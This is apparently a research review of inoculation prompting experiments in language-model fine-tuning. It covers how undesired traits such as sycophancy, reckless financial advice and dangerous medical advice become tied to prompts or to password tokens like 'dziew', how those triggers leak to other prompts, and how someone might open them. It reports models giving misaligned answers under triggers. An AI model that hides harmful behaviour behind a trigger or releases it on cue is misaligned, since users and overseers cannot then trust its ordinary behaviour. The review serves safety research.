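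A prompt with the opposite meaning can open a lock, though the two prompts share most of their important words. Tan and colleagues had seen something similar when they fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on lists of numbers written by a model that had been told to love owls. The fine-tuning raised the share of answers naming the owl as a favourite animal from about 10% to 25%. A training prompt about hating owls prevented this rise as well as one about loving them, but a prompt about loving birds did not. Both the locked model and the owl model seem to have responded more to particular words than to what the prompt asked for.

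*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a more general account by comparing a model's internal activations just before it responds under different system prompts. Prompts that produce activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt bring back more of the suppressed behaviour, and this similarity predicts a prompt's effect better than similarity in the text alone. An evaluator could use this to choose which other prompts to test, but only if they know the inoculation prompt.

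The better a prompt suppresses a trait, the more strongly it may trigger that trait afterwards. Dubiński and colleagues cite an experiment in which Bejjani fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice. How well a prompt prevented emergent misalignment correlated almost perfectly with how strongly it triggered misalignment when he reused it. We would expect this result if inoculation mostly makes the behaviour depend on the prompt instead of removing it.

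### What narrows the trigger, and triggers nobody wrote

The looseness of the trigger varies a great deal between inoculation prompts. Dubiński and colleagues repeated the Hitler experiment with a prompt that told the model to answer personal questions as a well-known person of the 20th century might have. None of the resulting models gave the name Hitler without a system prompt, or even with the training prompt when "well-known" or "20th-century" was deleted. The full prompt produced the name 90% of the time, and some paraphrases that kept its whole meaning also worked. So the same answers, trained in the same way, gave a wide trigger with one prompt and a fairly narrow one with another. Nobody has a reliable way to predict how wide the trigger will be.

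Even in the narrow version, some system prompts that never brought out the name raised the rate of misaligned answers, from 2% without a system prompt to as much as 13%.

On-policy data helps somewhat. Dubiński and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B answer trivia questions under a prompt that asked for obviously wrong answers to such questions and truthful help with everything else. They discarded every response containing a word that began with "a", so that a model trained on its own answers would still have something to learn. They then trained GPT-4.1 under the same prompt, on either its own remaining answers or Qwen3-32B's.

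With that prompt restored, the model gave misaligned answers to general questions 21.6% of the time after training on Qwen's responses and 11.6% after training on its own (on-policy training). The prompt limits lying to trivia, so the model was not following instructions when it gave these answers. After on-policy training, two similar prompts, one about obvious answers and one about right answers, no longer produced any misalignment. But on-policy training had no advantage in a repeat of the comparison on Qwen3-32B with a longer prompt.

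Written reasoning seems to help too. DeepSeek-V3.1 was misaligned 18.4% of the time under the training prompt when trained on another model's answers alone, and 3.1% when the training data also included that model's reasoning. Part of this drop had another cause, because the rate was still only 6.3% when the researchers deleted the reasoning but kept its empty tags. These results help explain the success in production training, though they come from fine-tuning, which can only approximate reinforcement learning.

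Varying the instruction does not guarantee a safe result. In the educational version of the insecure-code dataset, users give many legitimate reasons for wanting vulnerable code. GPT-4.1 models trained on it looked aligned in ordinary tests, but when Dubiński and colleagues put the test questions in a similar classroom setting, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. For GPT-4o, the figure was 0.3%.

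A model can also learn a trigger when nobody adds an instruction. Dubiński and colleagues mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. With no system prompt, misalignment stayed below 0.4% in GPT-4o and 2.1% in GPT-4.1, even when 90% of the data was insecure code. With a system prompt to format answers as Python strings, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when only 20% of the training data was insecure code. Other models, trained on ordinary recipes and poisonous fish recipes, gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but one gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

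Further training on 10,000 harmless examples left much less of the behaviour. GPT-4o's rate under the coding prompt fell to 0.41%, about ten times its rate without the prompt but only around ten answers out of 2,400. The mixed-data results are more concerning, because the rates are much higher and developers routinely mix data from many sources.

### How much of the benefit comes from any fixed prompt

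If every training example opens with the same sentence, a model may tie everything it learns to that sentence, whatever the sentence means. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, call this conditionalisation. A trait is conditionalised to a pattern when it is much stronger with the pattern than under varied prompts without it. Removing the prompt at test time then weakens the trait simply because the test no longer resembles the training. A researcher who compares an inoculated model with one trained under the test prompt would count this weakening as a benefit of inoculation.

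To measure the effect, Riché and Warncke repeated earlier inoculation experiments and added runs with irrelevant prompts. One was "Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise," and another described the model as a perfume designer in New York. They also tried thousands of wordings of the inoculation prompt, keeping the request without using a fixed string.

In an experiment on answers that were both French and playful, irrelevant prompts partly or fully suppressed the traits. The fixed inoculation prompt weakened both traits, although only the playfulness was undesired. Rewording it restored most of the French but only a little of the playfulness. On insecure code, one irrelevant prompt considerably reduced emergent misalignment, and rewording the inoculation prompt eliminated its benefit. Even training under Qwen's default system prompt and testing under a plain helpful-assistant prompt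 reduced emergent misalignment.

The effect did not appear in the experiment with Spanish capitals, where irrelevant prompts made both traits carry over better to new requests. Riché and Warncke conclude that conditionalisation accounts for part of the measured benefit in at least some cases, and that the share depends strongly on the experiment. They trained only one model for each condition, so a single odd result, such as one irrelevant prompt working where others did not, could be due to chance.

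Other evidence shows that the prompt's wording does matter. Tan and colleagues' meaningless marker was just as fixed as their working prompts, but it did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their inoculated models also kept writing insecure code without the prompt, which they should have stopped doing if everything they learned depended on it. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* tests three models of 6.9 billion parameters and finds that strong inoculation cuts emergent misalignment from around 7% to 0.2–0.3%, more than placebo prompts do. Some of the protection remains even when the inoculation prompt is present at test time, which is hard to explain if training merely made the behaviour depend on the prompt.

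Both effects therefore seem real, but the evidence doesn't support a general estimate of their relative size. Conditionalisation is useful for someone who wants a lock, because it lets an arbitrary string become a trigger even if the string contains no instruction. However, it can also lock away the desired trait.

### Harmful examples and nothing to compare them with

*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that a lock can form without contrast. Saxena trained three open models on harmful advice alone. Every request ended with an instruction to respond only within start and end tags, and every answer did so. The instruction has nothing to do with harm, so it is closer to Riché and Warncke's irrelevant prompts than to inoculation. Saxena then asked the models general questions with and without the instruction.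 The table gives the share of misaligned responses.

| Model | Medical, trigger absent | Medical, trigger present | Finance, absent | Finance, present | Sports, absent | Sports, present |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.0% | 22.8% | 16.25% | 40.00% | 2.50% | 25.00% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.2% | 13.0% | 13.75% | 21.25% | 1.25% | 8.75% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 1.0% | 12.2% | 6.25% | 32.50% | 2.50% | 26.25% |

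On medical advice, the models showed the behaviour almost only when the trigger was present, even though this training included no harmless examples. Adding harmless examples made no clear difference. Qwen's rate without the trigger was 0.0% with no harmless data and 0.5% with the largest amount. Saxena concludes that a trigger is enough to confine the behaviour and that contrast with harmless examples plays no part.

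Saxena's own finance results don't fit that conclusion. Without the trigger, the rates were well above zero for all three models. When he added 20% harmless data, Qwen's rate fell from 16.25% to 2.50%, Llama's from 13.75% to 6.25% and Gemma's from 6.25% to zero. However, a passage in the same appendix still gives the old range for the mixed data. All the finance and sports rates are multiples of 1.25%, which suggests that each is based on 80 responses, not the 400 he describes. If so, the improvement from harmless data in the sports case would be only one or two responses per model. Qwen's finance rate would have dropped from 13 responses to 2, which is harder to attribute to chance.

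Saxena suggests that financial ideas such as risk and return appear in so much general text that a model can't easily keep the harmful advice separate. This is plausible, but it remains a guess because the evidence covers only three subjects.

He also reworded the trigger. In Qwen, the original instruction produced misaligned answers 21.8% of the time, a close paraphrase 11.2% and a vaguer version 10.0%. With no instruction, the rate was less than 0.2%. In a second test, the training instruction told the model to begin its response with "it looks like a duck". The rate was 17.5% with that phrase, 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck" and 15.0% with "it's probably a duck".

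Saxena takes these results as proof that the models respond to the trigger's meaning, though a model that had only learned to react to particular words would produce them too. Both paraphrases of the first instruction name the same two tags, and every variant of the second contains the word "duck". The start tag may be a second cue, because the harmful answers in training began with it. Once the instruction has made the model write that tag, its response already resembles the training data. Saxena did not try an unrelated formatting instruction, which would have helped to separate these explanations.

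Whichever explanation is right, prompts other than the exact training string also triggered the behaviour. Training with a single fixed trigger can bring a behaviour's rate close to zero under the prompts that evaluators normally use, even without any harmless examples. But how broadly the trigger generalises then depends on how the model extrapolates, and this has varied between prompts, subjects and even repeated runs of the same training. A provider who filtered out the exact sentence would still miss an unknown number of others that trigger the behaviour. Dymkiewicz and colleagues respond to this problem with stratified inoculation prompting, which they used as the comparison in their French experiment.

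## Adding clean examples to narrow the trigger or to weaken it

In stratified inoculation prompting, the desired trait appears under many prompts in the training data but the undesired trait appears under only one, a contrast that plain inoculation lacks. The trainer picks out a small set of examples that are almost certainly clean and gives them a variety of non-eliciting prompts, which do not call for the undesired trait. Every other example, including any doubtful one, keeps the inoculation prompt.

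### How the method divides the data

Dymkiewicz and colleagues draw the prompts for clean examples from four categories, in roughly equal shares. One of their models learns from reckless financial advice, and its inoculation prompt is "You give reckless financial advice." Its clean examples get:

- neutral prompts, such as "Be helpful." or no system prompt at all
- unrelated statements, such as "Honey can remain edible for very long periods."
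- requests for the opposite behaviour in positive wording, such as "You provide careful, responsible financial guidance."
- a direct negation, which quotes the inoculation prompt and tells the model not to follow it.

The neutral prompts and unrelated statements teach the model to show the desired trait in ordinary conversation. The opposite requests and the negation address a known failure of plain inoculation, in which a prompt that forbids the behaviour still triggers it. The negation contains the inoculation prompt word for word and is always paired with a clean answer.

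Clean examples are scarce, so the trainer repeats them. The main version trains on about 5,000 examples, counting repeats. Of these, 1,250 come from 250 distinct clean examples, which appear five times each and can have a different prompt each time. The other 3,750 are mixed examples, which appear once each.

Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested the method on six combinations of model and traits.

| Undesired trait | Desired trait | Model |
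|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Introducing itself as an assistant | Mistral Small 3.2 (24B) |
| Capital letters | French | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
| Poetic style | Stating how confident it is | Llama 3.1 (8B) |
| Dangerous advice on extreme sports | Historical context | Qwen 2.5 (7B) |
| Reckless financial advice | Technical terminology | OLMo 2 (32B) |
| Dangerous medical advice | Advice that depends on circumstances | Llama 3.1 (70B) |

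For each combination, the researchers prepared 5,000 requests, each with one mixed and one clean answer. In most cases, a language model wrote the clean answer by removing the undesired trait from the mixed one and changing as little else as possible. The researchers therefore always knew which examples were clean, whereas a developer with real data would have to identify them.

### Results against ordinary fine-tuning and plain inoculation

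The table below compares three ways of training on the same 250 distinct clean examples. Ordinary fine-tuning adds no special prompt, and plain inoculation adds the inoculation prompt to every example. Neither repeats the clean examples, so mixed examples fill 95% of their training positions. Scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, measured under a plain helpful-assistant prompt and averaged over three training runs.

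| Undesired trait | Desired trait: ordinary | Desired: plain inoculation | Desired: stratified | Undesired trait: ordinary | Undesired: plain inoculation | Undesired: stratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 99.5 | 93.6 | 95.4 | 69.2 | 47.1 | 22.9 |
| Capital letters | 32.0 | 52.9 | 71.2 | 83.0 | 11.5 | 4.7 |
| Poetic style | 83.4 | 67.9 | 81.0 | 67.4 | 16.4 | 11.4 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 84.1 | 76.7 | 83.0 | 81.8 | 58.3 | 22.5 |
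| Financial advice | 89.6 | 87.9 | 80.1 | 89.9 | 76.7 | 17.4 |
| Medical advice | 84.7 | 82.9 | 90.2 | 94.7 | 73.3 | 22.9 |

The stratified models showed the undesired trait least in all six cases. The improvement over plain inoculation was largest for harmful advice, where plain inoculation had left most of the behaviour in place. For sycophancy, capitals and medical advice, the stratified models scored no higher than they had before fine-tuning.

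They also showed more of the desired trait than the plainly inoculated models in five cases, although the differences for self-introduction and historical context could be due to chance. The exception was financial advice, where technical terminology dropped by 7.8 points. This may be because the mixed answers contained more jargon. A model trained only on mixed financial answers scored 89.5 for terminology, compared with 83.1 for one trained only on clean answers, so learning less from the mixed answers would lower the score.

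Leakage is the undesired trait's average score across six kinds of non-eliciting prompt. For the financial model, three of these were no system prompt, a negation of the inoculation prompt and a prompt about an astronomer. The other three shared a keyword with the inoculation prompt (a driving instructor who warns against reckless manoeuvres), its subject (a retail banker) or its sentence structure ("You give thorough financial advice."). Averaged across the six models, leakage was 52.9 for plain inoculation and 22.4 for the stratified method. In all three harmful-advice models, prompts with the same sentence structure as the inoculation prompt caused the most leakage.

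Training on 5,000 distinct clean examples still did better, with an average leakage of 15.8. In the paper, the stratified method produced clearly higher leakage than the clean-only models in four of the six cases, with the widest gap for financial advice (28.6 against 3.9). This is less favourable than the August post, in which Dymkiewicz and colleagues reported that the method brought leakage down to the level of clean-only models.

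These averages cover only prompts that the researchers wrote in advance. They did not search for the prompts that would bring out the most undesired behaviour, so other prompts could bring out much more of it. They also reran one of Dubiński and colleagues' experiments, in which Qwen3-32B learns to give obviously wrong answers. As in the original experiment, harmless prompts brought out little misalignment. The plainly inoculated model gave 5 misaligned answers out of 742, and the stratified model gave 6 out of 731. With so few cases, the comparison can't show whether the stratified method reduces misalignment under harmless prompts.

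The researchers tested the harmful-advice models for emergent misalignment with 48 general questions, each asked 25 times. The table shows the percentage of coherent answers that were harmful.

| Training data | Before fine-tuning | Ordinary | Plain inoculation | Stratified | All clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial advice | 3.3% | 76.0% | 28.5% | 12.6% | 17.4% |
| Extreme-sports advice | 7.1% | 33.9% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 4.0% |
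| Medical advice | 4.0% | 59.9% | 29.3% | 10.6% | 11.7% |

The stratified models did better than the plainly inoculated ones in all three cases. They also appear to do better than the all-clean models, which never saw a harmful example, but those differences are within the margin of error. The financial results are harder to interpret because many answers were too incoherent to count. About 36% of the stratified model's answers passed the coherence check, compared with about 20% for the all-clean model and 97% for the model before fine-tuning. When the total includes incoherent answers, roughly 4.6% of the stratified model's answers were harmful, compared with 3.5% for the all-clean model, so the all-clean model does better on this measure. Plain inoculation is still the worst of the three, at about 14%.

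The toughest comparison for the stratified method is with a model trained for just as long on only the 250 clean examples. This training corrupted many of the financial model's answers, but in four of the six cases it produced the desired trait about as strongly as the stratified method did. On medical advice, for example, the clean-only model scored 90.8 for the desired trait and 17.1 for leakage, compared with 90.2 and 29.7 for the stratified model. Apart from the financial case, the stratified method had a real advantage only in historical context, where it scored 83.0 for the desired trait against the clean-only model's 66.2.

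### Separating the prompts from the repetition

The stratified method removes the inoculation prompt from the clean examples, gives them varied prompts, and repeats them. The next table shows leakage scores as these changes are added one at a time. In the first three columns, each clean example appears once, so only the prompts differ.

| Undesired trait | Inoculation prompt on everything | One neutral prompt on clean examples | Varied prompts on clean examples | Varied prompts and repetition |
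|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 50.8 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 25.3 |
| Capital letters | 31.4 | 28.9 | 9.8 | 5.2 |
| Poetic style | 19.8 | 29.8 | 24.4 | 14.1 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 61.7 | 50.8 | 41.8 | 31.6 |
| Financial advice | 80.5 | 61.8 | 44.7 | 28.6 |
| Medical advice | 75.2 | 56.1 | 58.5 | 29.7 |
| Average | 53.2 | 43.1 | 34.8 | 22.4 |

Each change lowered leakage by a similar amount on average, but the effects varied widely between cases. Giving the clean examples a neutral prompt produced most of the improvement for sycophancy but did little for capital letters. Varying the prompts cut leakage by about two thirds for capital letters but made no clear difference for medical advice, where leakage fell again only with repetition.

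In the poetic-style case, adding a single neutral prompt raised leakage from 19.8 with plain inoculation to 29.8. Varied prompts resulted in 24.4, and only combining variety with repetition brought leakage below 19.8. One possible explanation is that when plain prose appears only after "You are a helpful assistant.", the model learns to write plainly after that exact sentence and poetically after anything else. Whatever the cause, adding only one type of contrast may widen the trigger instead of narrowing it.

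*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* reports a link between a prompt's effect and the internal state it produces, which offers a reason why variety usually helps. For capital letters, the rank correlation between the two was 0.90 and 0.92 in two plainly inoculated Qwen2.5 models, where 1 would mean a perfect match in ordering. For similarity between the prompts' texts, the correlations were −0.24 and −0.19, so it was no use as a guide. A trainer therefore can't find the risky prompts just by looking for similar wording, and covering many kinds of prompt is a reasonable substitute. The evidence is only correlational, and none of these models had stratified training.

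To compare the kinds of prompt, Dymkiewicz and colleagues retrained the models without one category at a time, dividing its positions among the other three. Leakage rose by 2.0 points without the direct negation and by 1.5 without the opposite requests. Dropping the neutral prompts or the unrelated statements had no clear effect. The most useful prompts were therefore those close in subject to the inoculation prompt but opposed to it. These effects are small compared with the differences in the table, perhaps because the remaining categories overlap heavily with the missing one.

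Repeating the clean examples five times reduced leakage and strengthened the desired trait, even when all of them kept the inoculation prompt. The stratified method repeated the same examples five times and improved both results further. The two versions differ only in the clean examples' prompts, so the prompts must account for the additional gain.

To compare different amounts of repetition, the researchers put each score x on a common scale:

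normalised score = (x − b) / (a − b)

Here b is the model's score before fine-tuning and a is the score of a reference model. For the desired trait, the reference model was trained only on clean examples, and for the undesired trait, only on mixed ones. Values below 0 count as 0, and values above 1 count as 1. For example, the stratified financial model's score for technical terminology becomes (80.1 − 48.9) / (83.1 − 48.9), or 0.91. This is the retention of the desired trait, which the results below give out of 100.

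Repeating 50 distinct clean examples until they filled half the training positions lowered normalised leakage by 25 points compared with using each one once. Doing the same with 250 examples lowered it by about 13 points. However, raising the share of positions filled by those 250 examples from a quarter to a half increased leakage slightly, largely because of the financial case. At a quarter of the positions, repeating 250 examples five times led to slightly less leakage than using 1,250 distinct examples once each, with no clear difference in the desired trait. A trainer short of clean data therefore loses little by repeating the available examples, at least up to a point.

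The clean examples also have to show the desired trait. In one experiment, 90% of the training data was answers in French capitals under the inoculation prompt, and the researchers varied the remaining 10%. When that 10% was French in ordinary case, the models scored between 61.4 and 68.8 for French under the helpful-assistant prompt. The French answers did not need to resemble the rest of the data, since French solutions to school maths problems produced a score of 63.5. But when the remaining 10% showed neither French nor capitals, the score was 2.1 or 2.3, about the same as before fine-tuning.

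In that last comparison, nine out of ten training answers were in French, but all of the French answers came with the inoculation prompt, and the models learned to tie French to that prompt. A trainer who wants the desired trait to appear without the prompt therefore has to include examples that show it without the prompt. A trainer who wants to lock every trait in the mixed examples behind the prompt could use contrasting examples that show none of those traits.

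An earlier test of selective prompting had less consistent results. In *Selective Inoculation*, the undesired traits were evil, hallucination and sycophancy, and the desired trait was either writing in capitals or citing sources. Adding the inoculation prompt only to the bad examples helped preserve the capitals but made almost no difference to citing sources. This test and the stratified experiments suggest that the benefit depends heavily on the desired trait.

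### Why one labelling error does more harm than the other

A developer with real data needs a classifier to find the clean examples, and the classifier will make mistakes. It may label a mixed example as clean, which puts a harmful answer under an ordinary prompt, or label a clean example as mixed, which puts a harmless answer under the inoculation prompt. Dymkiewicz and colleagues deliberately introduced both errors by randomly swapping answers within their pairs.

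Labelling mixed examples as clean increased average leakage from 22.4 with no errors to 29.7 when 5% of the supposedly clean examples were mixed, 43.8 at 25% and 58.9 at 50%. Leakage at 50% was worse than with plain inoculation, so an unreliable classifier can cancel the method's benefit. Repetition magnifies these mistakes. At 5%, only about a dozen distinct examples were mislabelled, but each appeared five times under ordinary prompts.

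The opposite error, putting clean answers under the inoculation prompt, did almost no damage. Even when half of the answers under that prompt were clean, average leakage was 20.1, slightly lower than with no errors. About 1,875 positions were wrongly labelled in that case, while the dozen mistakes that had raised leakage by seven points involved only 60.

The two errors teach the model different things. In the French case, an answer in capitals under "Be helpful.", the kind of prompt that users will have, is direct evidence that capitals belong in ordinary conversation, where the trainer doesn't want them. An ordinary-case answer under "You write every response in ALL CAPS" shows only that the model sometimes ignores this instruction. It doesn't encourage capitals under other prompts, and it contains the French that the trainer wants to keep.

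When the researchers introduced both errors at once, the results were mostly similar to those from the harmful error alone. With half of each group mislabelled, leakage was 52.1, a little lower than when only the mixed examples were mislabelled. For sycophancy, however, the combination produced slightly more leakage than the harmful error alone.

These results favour a classifier that accepts an example as clean only when there is little doubt. Leaving clean examples under the inoculation prompt removes some useful contrast but does little to loosen the trigger. The experiment may be too optimistic, though, because its errors were random. A real classifier might consistently miss the same subtle form of bad advice, and the model would then see that form repeatedly under ordinary prompts.

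### Weakening the prompt by dilution

A stratified model still shows the undesired trait under the inoculation prompt. In the French case, it scored 90.6 for capitals with that prompt. For developers who want to reduce this too, the harmless labelling error suggests dilution, in which the trainer deliberately pairs some clean responses with the inoculation prompt. This weakens the link between the prompt and the trait, whereas building a lock strengthens it.

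Dymkiewicz and colleagues replaced 0%, 5%, 25% or 50% of the mixed responses under the inoculation prompt with their clean counterparts and changed nothing else. The clean responses were part of the same training run, not used to repair the model afterwards. The counts in the table are for four of the six models, and the other two had almost the same counts. The remaining columns are averages over all six models, showing how much of the desired trait was retained on the normalised scale and the unnormalised scores for the undesired trait.

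| Replaced | Mixed responses under the prompt | Clean responses under the prompt | Desired trait retained | Undesired trait, no system prompt | Undesired trait, other non-eliciting prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3,750 | 0 | 97.0 | 19.9 | 22.9 |
| 5% | 3,562 | 188 | 98.0 | 21.4 | 21.8 |
| 25% | 2,812 | 938 | 98.3 | 19.8 | 21.2 |
| 50% | 1,875 | 1,875 | 98.4 | 19.6 | 20.2 |

Under the inoculation prompt itself, the undesired trait fell in all six cases, roughly in proportion to the share of mixed responses that remained, though much of it was left even at 50%. Under other prompts, little changed on average. Leakage under the other non-eliciting prompts dropped clearly for medical advice, from 30.5 to 19.9, and less so for extreme sports and poetic style. For financial advice, it was slightly higher at 50% than at 0%, but the difference was within the margin of error.

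The French case illustrates the proportional fall. Without dilution, training paired the request for capitals with an answer in capitals all 3,745 times it appeared. At 25% dilution, 2,809 of the answers were in capitals and 936 in ordinary case. If the model reproduced those proportions, it would use capitals 75% of the time when asked. At 50%, the split was 1,873 to 1,872, which would give a rate of about half.

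This is an interpretation of the averages, not something the experiment established, but it is what the training objective would favour. Suppose the model sees m mixed and c clean responses under one prompt, and nothing in the requests indicates which kind will follow. If q is the probability it gives to a mixed response, this part of the training error is

− m log q − c log(1 − q),

which is lowest when q = m / (m + c). That is the share of mixed responses in the data. The average score can't confirm that the model behaves this way, however. A model that writes half its answers entirely in capitals would score about the same as one that writes every answer half in capitals.

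Model size might also matter. *Inoculate Everything*, an essay that proposes adding context to all of a model's training data, suggests that a model may sometimes copy how common a behaviour is in a given situation and pay too little attention to the prompt. It also suggests, without experimental evidence, that smaller models may be more prone to this. Dilution worked in models from 7 to 70 billion parameters, but the traits differed between sizes, so the results don't show how size affects dilution.

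If the interpretation is right, dilution offers little protection against someone who keeps trying. A prompt that brings out the behaviour half the time has about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of doing so at least once in five independent attempts. Dilution is more useful against accidental triggering, where a user makes a single request that happens to resemble the inoculation prompt.

Dilution also requires many clean responses. At 50%, the researchers used 1,875 in addition to the 250 under ordinary prompts. They had enough because they had written a clean version of every answer, but the stratified method is for trainers who have only a few. Such a trainer could repeat the clean examples under the inoculation prompt, though that would be a different experiment. A cautious classifier would provide some dilution without extra work, because the doubtful examples that keep the inoculation prompt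 will include some clean ones.

Dilution might also teach the model to disregard instructions, because every diluted example pairs a bad system prompt with good behaviour. A commenter on *Any guesses for what's going on in Wichers et al. 3.6.1?* warns that such pairs might lead a model to ignore system prompts, and recommends avoiding them as far as possible.

The available tests of general ability don't settle the matter. Dymkiewicz and colleagues compared undiluted stratified models with ordinarily fine-tuned ones. The stratified models did better on mathematics and exam questions, but there was no clear average difference on a test of following instructions. Individual results on that test varied widely, from 8.4 points worse for the stratified sycophancy model to 7.2 points better for the financial one. The test also used no system prompt, so it could not show whether a model had learned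 to ignore one.

To weaken an inoculation prompt, the clean examples have to use that exact prompt. In a further test for the August post, Dymkiewicz and colleagues put some clean examples under rewordings of the prompt instead. The undesired trait then fell sharply under other rewordings that the model had not seen in training, but it remained high and almost unchanged under the original prompt. The post gives no figures for this test.

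The result makes sense because every training example with the original sentence still showed the undesired trait. The model could fit all the data only by treating that sentence differently from others with the same meaning. In the French case, the stratified models already made much of this distinction without any clean examples under rewordings, scoring 90.6 for capitals under the inoculation prompt but only 14.0 under other requests for capitals. Clean examples under rewordings therefore make the trigger depend more on the exact wording and less on what the prompt asks for, which is how a password should work.

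## Moving the behaviour onto a single password token

An inoculation prompt is a plain English sentence, so even if a stratified model responds to it precisely, anyone who wants reckless financial advice can type "You give reckless financial advice." and will probably get it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues therefore tried adding a password. In password-locked inoculation, every mixed example has a prompt such as "You give reckless financial advice only when dziew is present." The clean examples have a wrong password or none, and about 30% of them keep the inoculation prompt. The model should then give reckless advice only when the prompt contains *dziew*, which a provider could strip from requests.

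### What the examples teach

The table shows the training examples in the French experiment, counting repeats. All the responses are in French, in capitals for examples with the correct password and in ordinary case for the rest.

| System prompt | Correct password | Wrong password | No password |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompt | 3,745 | 280 | 93 |
| Neutral prompt | none | 164 | 55 |
| Unrelated statement | none | 164 | 55 |
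| Request for the opposite | none | 164 | 55 |
| Direct negation | none | 165 | 54 |

The wrong passwords come from a list of 24 tokens, including *natuur*, *telesc* and *holog*, and appear in the same clause as the real one. If a clean example has no system prompt, the wrong password appears in the sentence "Active only when natuur is present."

The 280 clean examples in the top row provide the closest contrast, because their prompts differ from those of the mixed examples by only one token. Reading the clause literally would not help the model. A prompt with the clause "only when natuur is present" contains *natuur* and so meets its own condition, but the answer is still in ordinary case. The model therefore has to learn from the examples that *dziew* matters and other tokens don't.

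The 93 examples beside them show that asking for capitals without a password is not enough to trigger the behaviour. The wrong passwords in the lower rows show that an unusual token does not change an ordinary conversation. The password-locked models of 2024 were also trained on examples with wrong passwords.

The four cells marked "none" are the gap in this design, because they leave open what the password does with an ordinary prompt.

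### Choosing the password

Dymkiewicz and colleagues looked for candidate passwords that were rare in their data and formed a single token within the prompt. They trained a model with each candidate once per setup and measured the gap in the undesired trait between the correct password and the strongest alternative they tried. They chose *dziew* because its smallest gap across the setups was larger than any other candidate's, and because the model still showed the desired trait about as well as a control without a password.

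Choosing the best-performing token this way could make passwords look somewhat more reliable than they usually are. But Dymkiewicz and colleagues report in their August post that *eiusmod* and *olduk* gave similar results, so the effect does not seem to depend on one particular token.

They also tried translations of the password and tokens with nearby embeddings, to see how easily something similar would unlock the behaviour. They compared single tokens with random strings of several tokens, and single tokens separated the two behaviours more cleanly, though the post gives neither figures nor a reason. One likely reason is that the pieces of a longer string also occur elsewhere, so part of the string may be enough to produce some of the behaviour. The three-word Latin trigger in the Gaperon models, for example, usually worked with its words in a different order. A single token can't be partially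 matched in this way, and changing its spelling usually produces different tokens with different embeddings.

A single token is a weak secret. The models in these experiments have vocabularies of roughly 100,000 to 150,000 tokens, so someone who knew how the lock worked could try them all. The letters *dziew* also begin common Polish words such as *dziewczyna* ("girl"), so a tokenizer might produce the password from ordinary Polish text. The researchers checked that the token was absent from their own data, but this doesn't rule out its appearing in what users write.

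### Scores with and without the password

After training, Dymkiewicz and colleagues gave each model the inoculation prompt with the correct password, with no password, with nine wrong passwords it had not seen in training, and with three altered forms of *dziew* (in square brackets, in capitals, and in the full-width letters used in East Asian typesetting). Each condition had 50 questions and three training runs.

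They also trained a control on the same examples in the same order, with the password clauses removed from the prompts. Comparison with this control shows how much the password changes beyond the effect of the examples.

The table gives average scores out of 100 for the undesired trait. The strongest alternative is the highest score with a wrong, altered or missing password. The scores before fine-tuning are for a plain helpful-assistant prompt, so they show the original model's normal behaviour, which may differ from its response to a request for the trait.

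| Undesired trait | Before fine-tuning | Correct password | No password | Strongest alternative | Matched control | Correct password, ordinary prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 27.8 | 75.1 | 22.5 | 39.6 | 66.2 | 45.7 |
| Capital letters | 4.9 | 87.2 | 6.6 | 6.6 | 78.3 | 2.9 |
| Poetic style | 7.1 | 70.2 | 12.0 | 15.7 | 57.9 | 29.9 |
| Extreme-sports advice | 16.1 | 88.3 | 26.1 | 30.2 | 78.7 | 26.2 |
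| Financial advice | 8.0 | 91.4 | 21.3 | 23.7 | 82.4 | 30.0 |
| Medical advice | 22.9 | 97.1 | 31.7 | 31.7 | 90.6 | 55.3 |

The password has a large effect in every case. In the financial model, replacing a wrong password with the right one raises the score from at most 23.7 to 91.4, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The lock also prevents access that stratified training still allowed. The stratified French model scored 90.6 for capitals when given its inoculation prompt, but the locked model scores 6.6 without the password.

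The models still show some of the undesired trait without the password, but not all of it is because the lock failed. The sycophancy model is slightly less sycophantic than it was before fine-tuning. The extreme-sports model scores ten points higher than before, but so does a model trained only on clean answers, which scores 26.7 under an ordinary prompt. Clean-only training gave scores of just 4.8 for financial advice and 18.1 for medical advice, so in those two cases the lock probably failed to suppress some harmful advice.

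Asking for the trait doesn't seem to increase it much. The locked financial model scores 20.8 with an ordinary prompt and no password, compared with 21.3 when the prompt asks for reckless advice. The medical model shows the largest increase, from 25.0 to 31.7. These comparisons are approximate because the ordinary-prompt test used 200 questions instead of 50.

The clearest weakness was the sycophancy model's response to *dziew* in square brackets. Its average score was 39.6, with a confidence interval from 21.4 to 68.0, so the three training runs probably behaved very differently. The other five models scored about the same for the bracketed version as for no password. Many tokenizers encode a word differently after a space than after a bracket. The password followed a space in training, so the bracketed version may contain a different token, depending on the model.

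The strongest alternative password's score is the highest of 13 averages, each based on a small sample, so it probably exaggerates how well a typical wrong password works. But the researchers did not search for strings that would open the lock, and a determined user might find a better one. The poetic-style scores are also based on fewer answers than planned, because in at least one condition only 18 of a run's 50 answers could be scored.

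### Why the password makes the trait stronger

With the correct password, every locked model shows more of the undesired trait than its matched control. The differences range from 6.5 points for medical advice to 12.3 for poetic style. The differences for capitals and financial advice could be due to chance.

Accidental dilution is the most likely explanation. Without the password clauses, the control trains on mixed and clean examples under the same inoculation prompt, so that prompt predicts the trait less reliably than the correct password does. In the French experiment, 3,745 of the 4,118 responses under the control's prompt (91%) are in capitals, compared with all 3,745 responses under the correct password in the locked model's training data.

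If the models reproduce these proportions, as the dilution results suggest, the control should show the trait about 91% as strongly as the locked model. Its actual scores are 82% to 93% of the locked model's, which roughly fits, but the researchers did not test this explanation directly.

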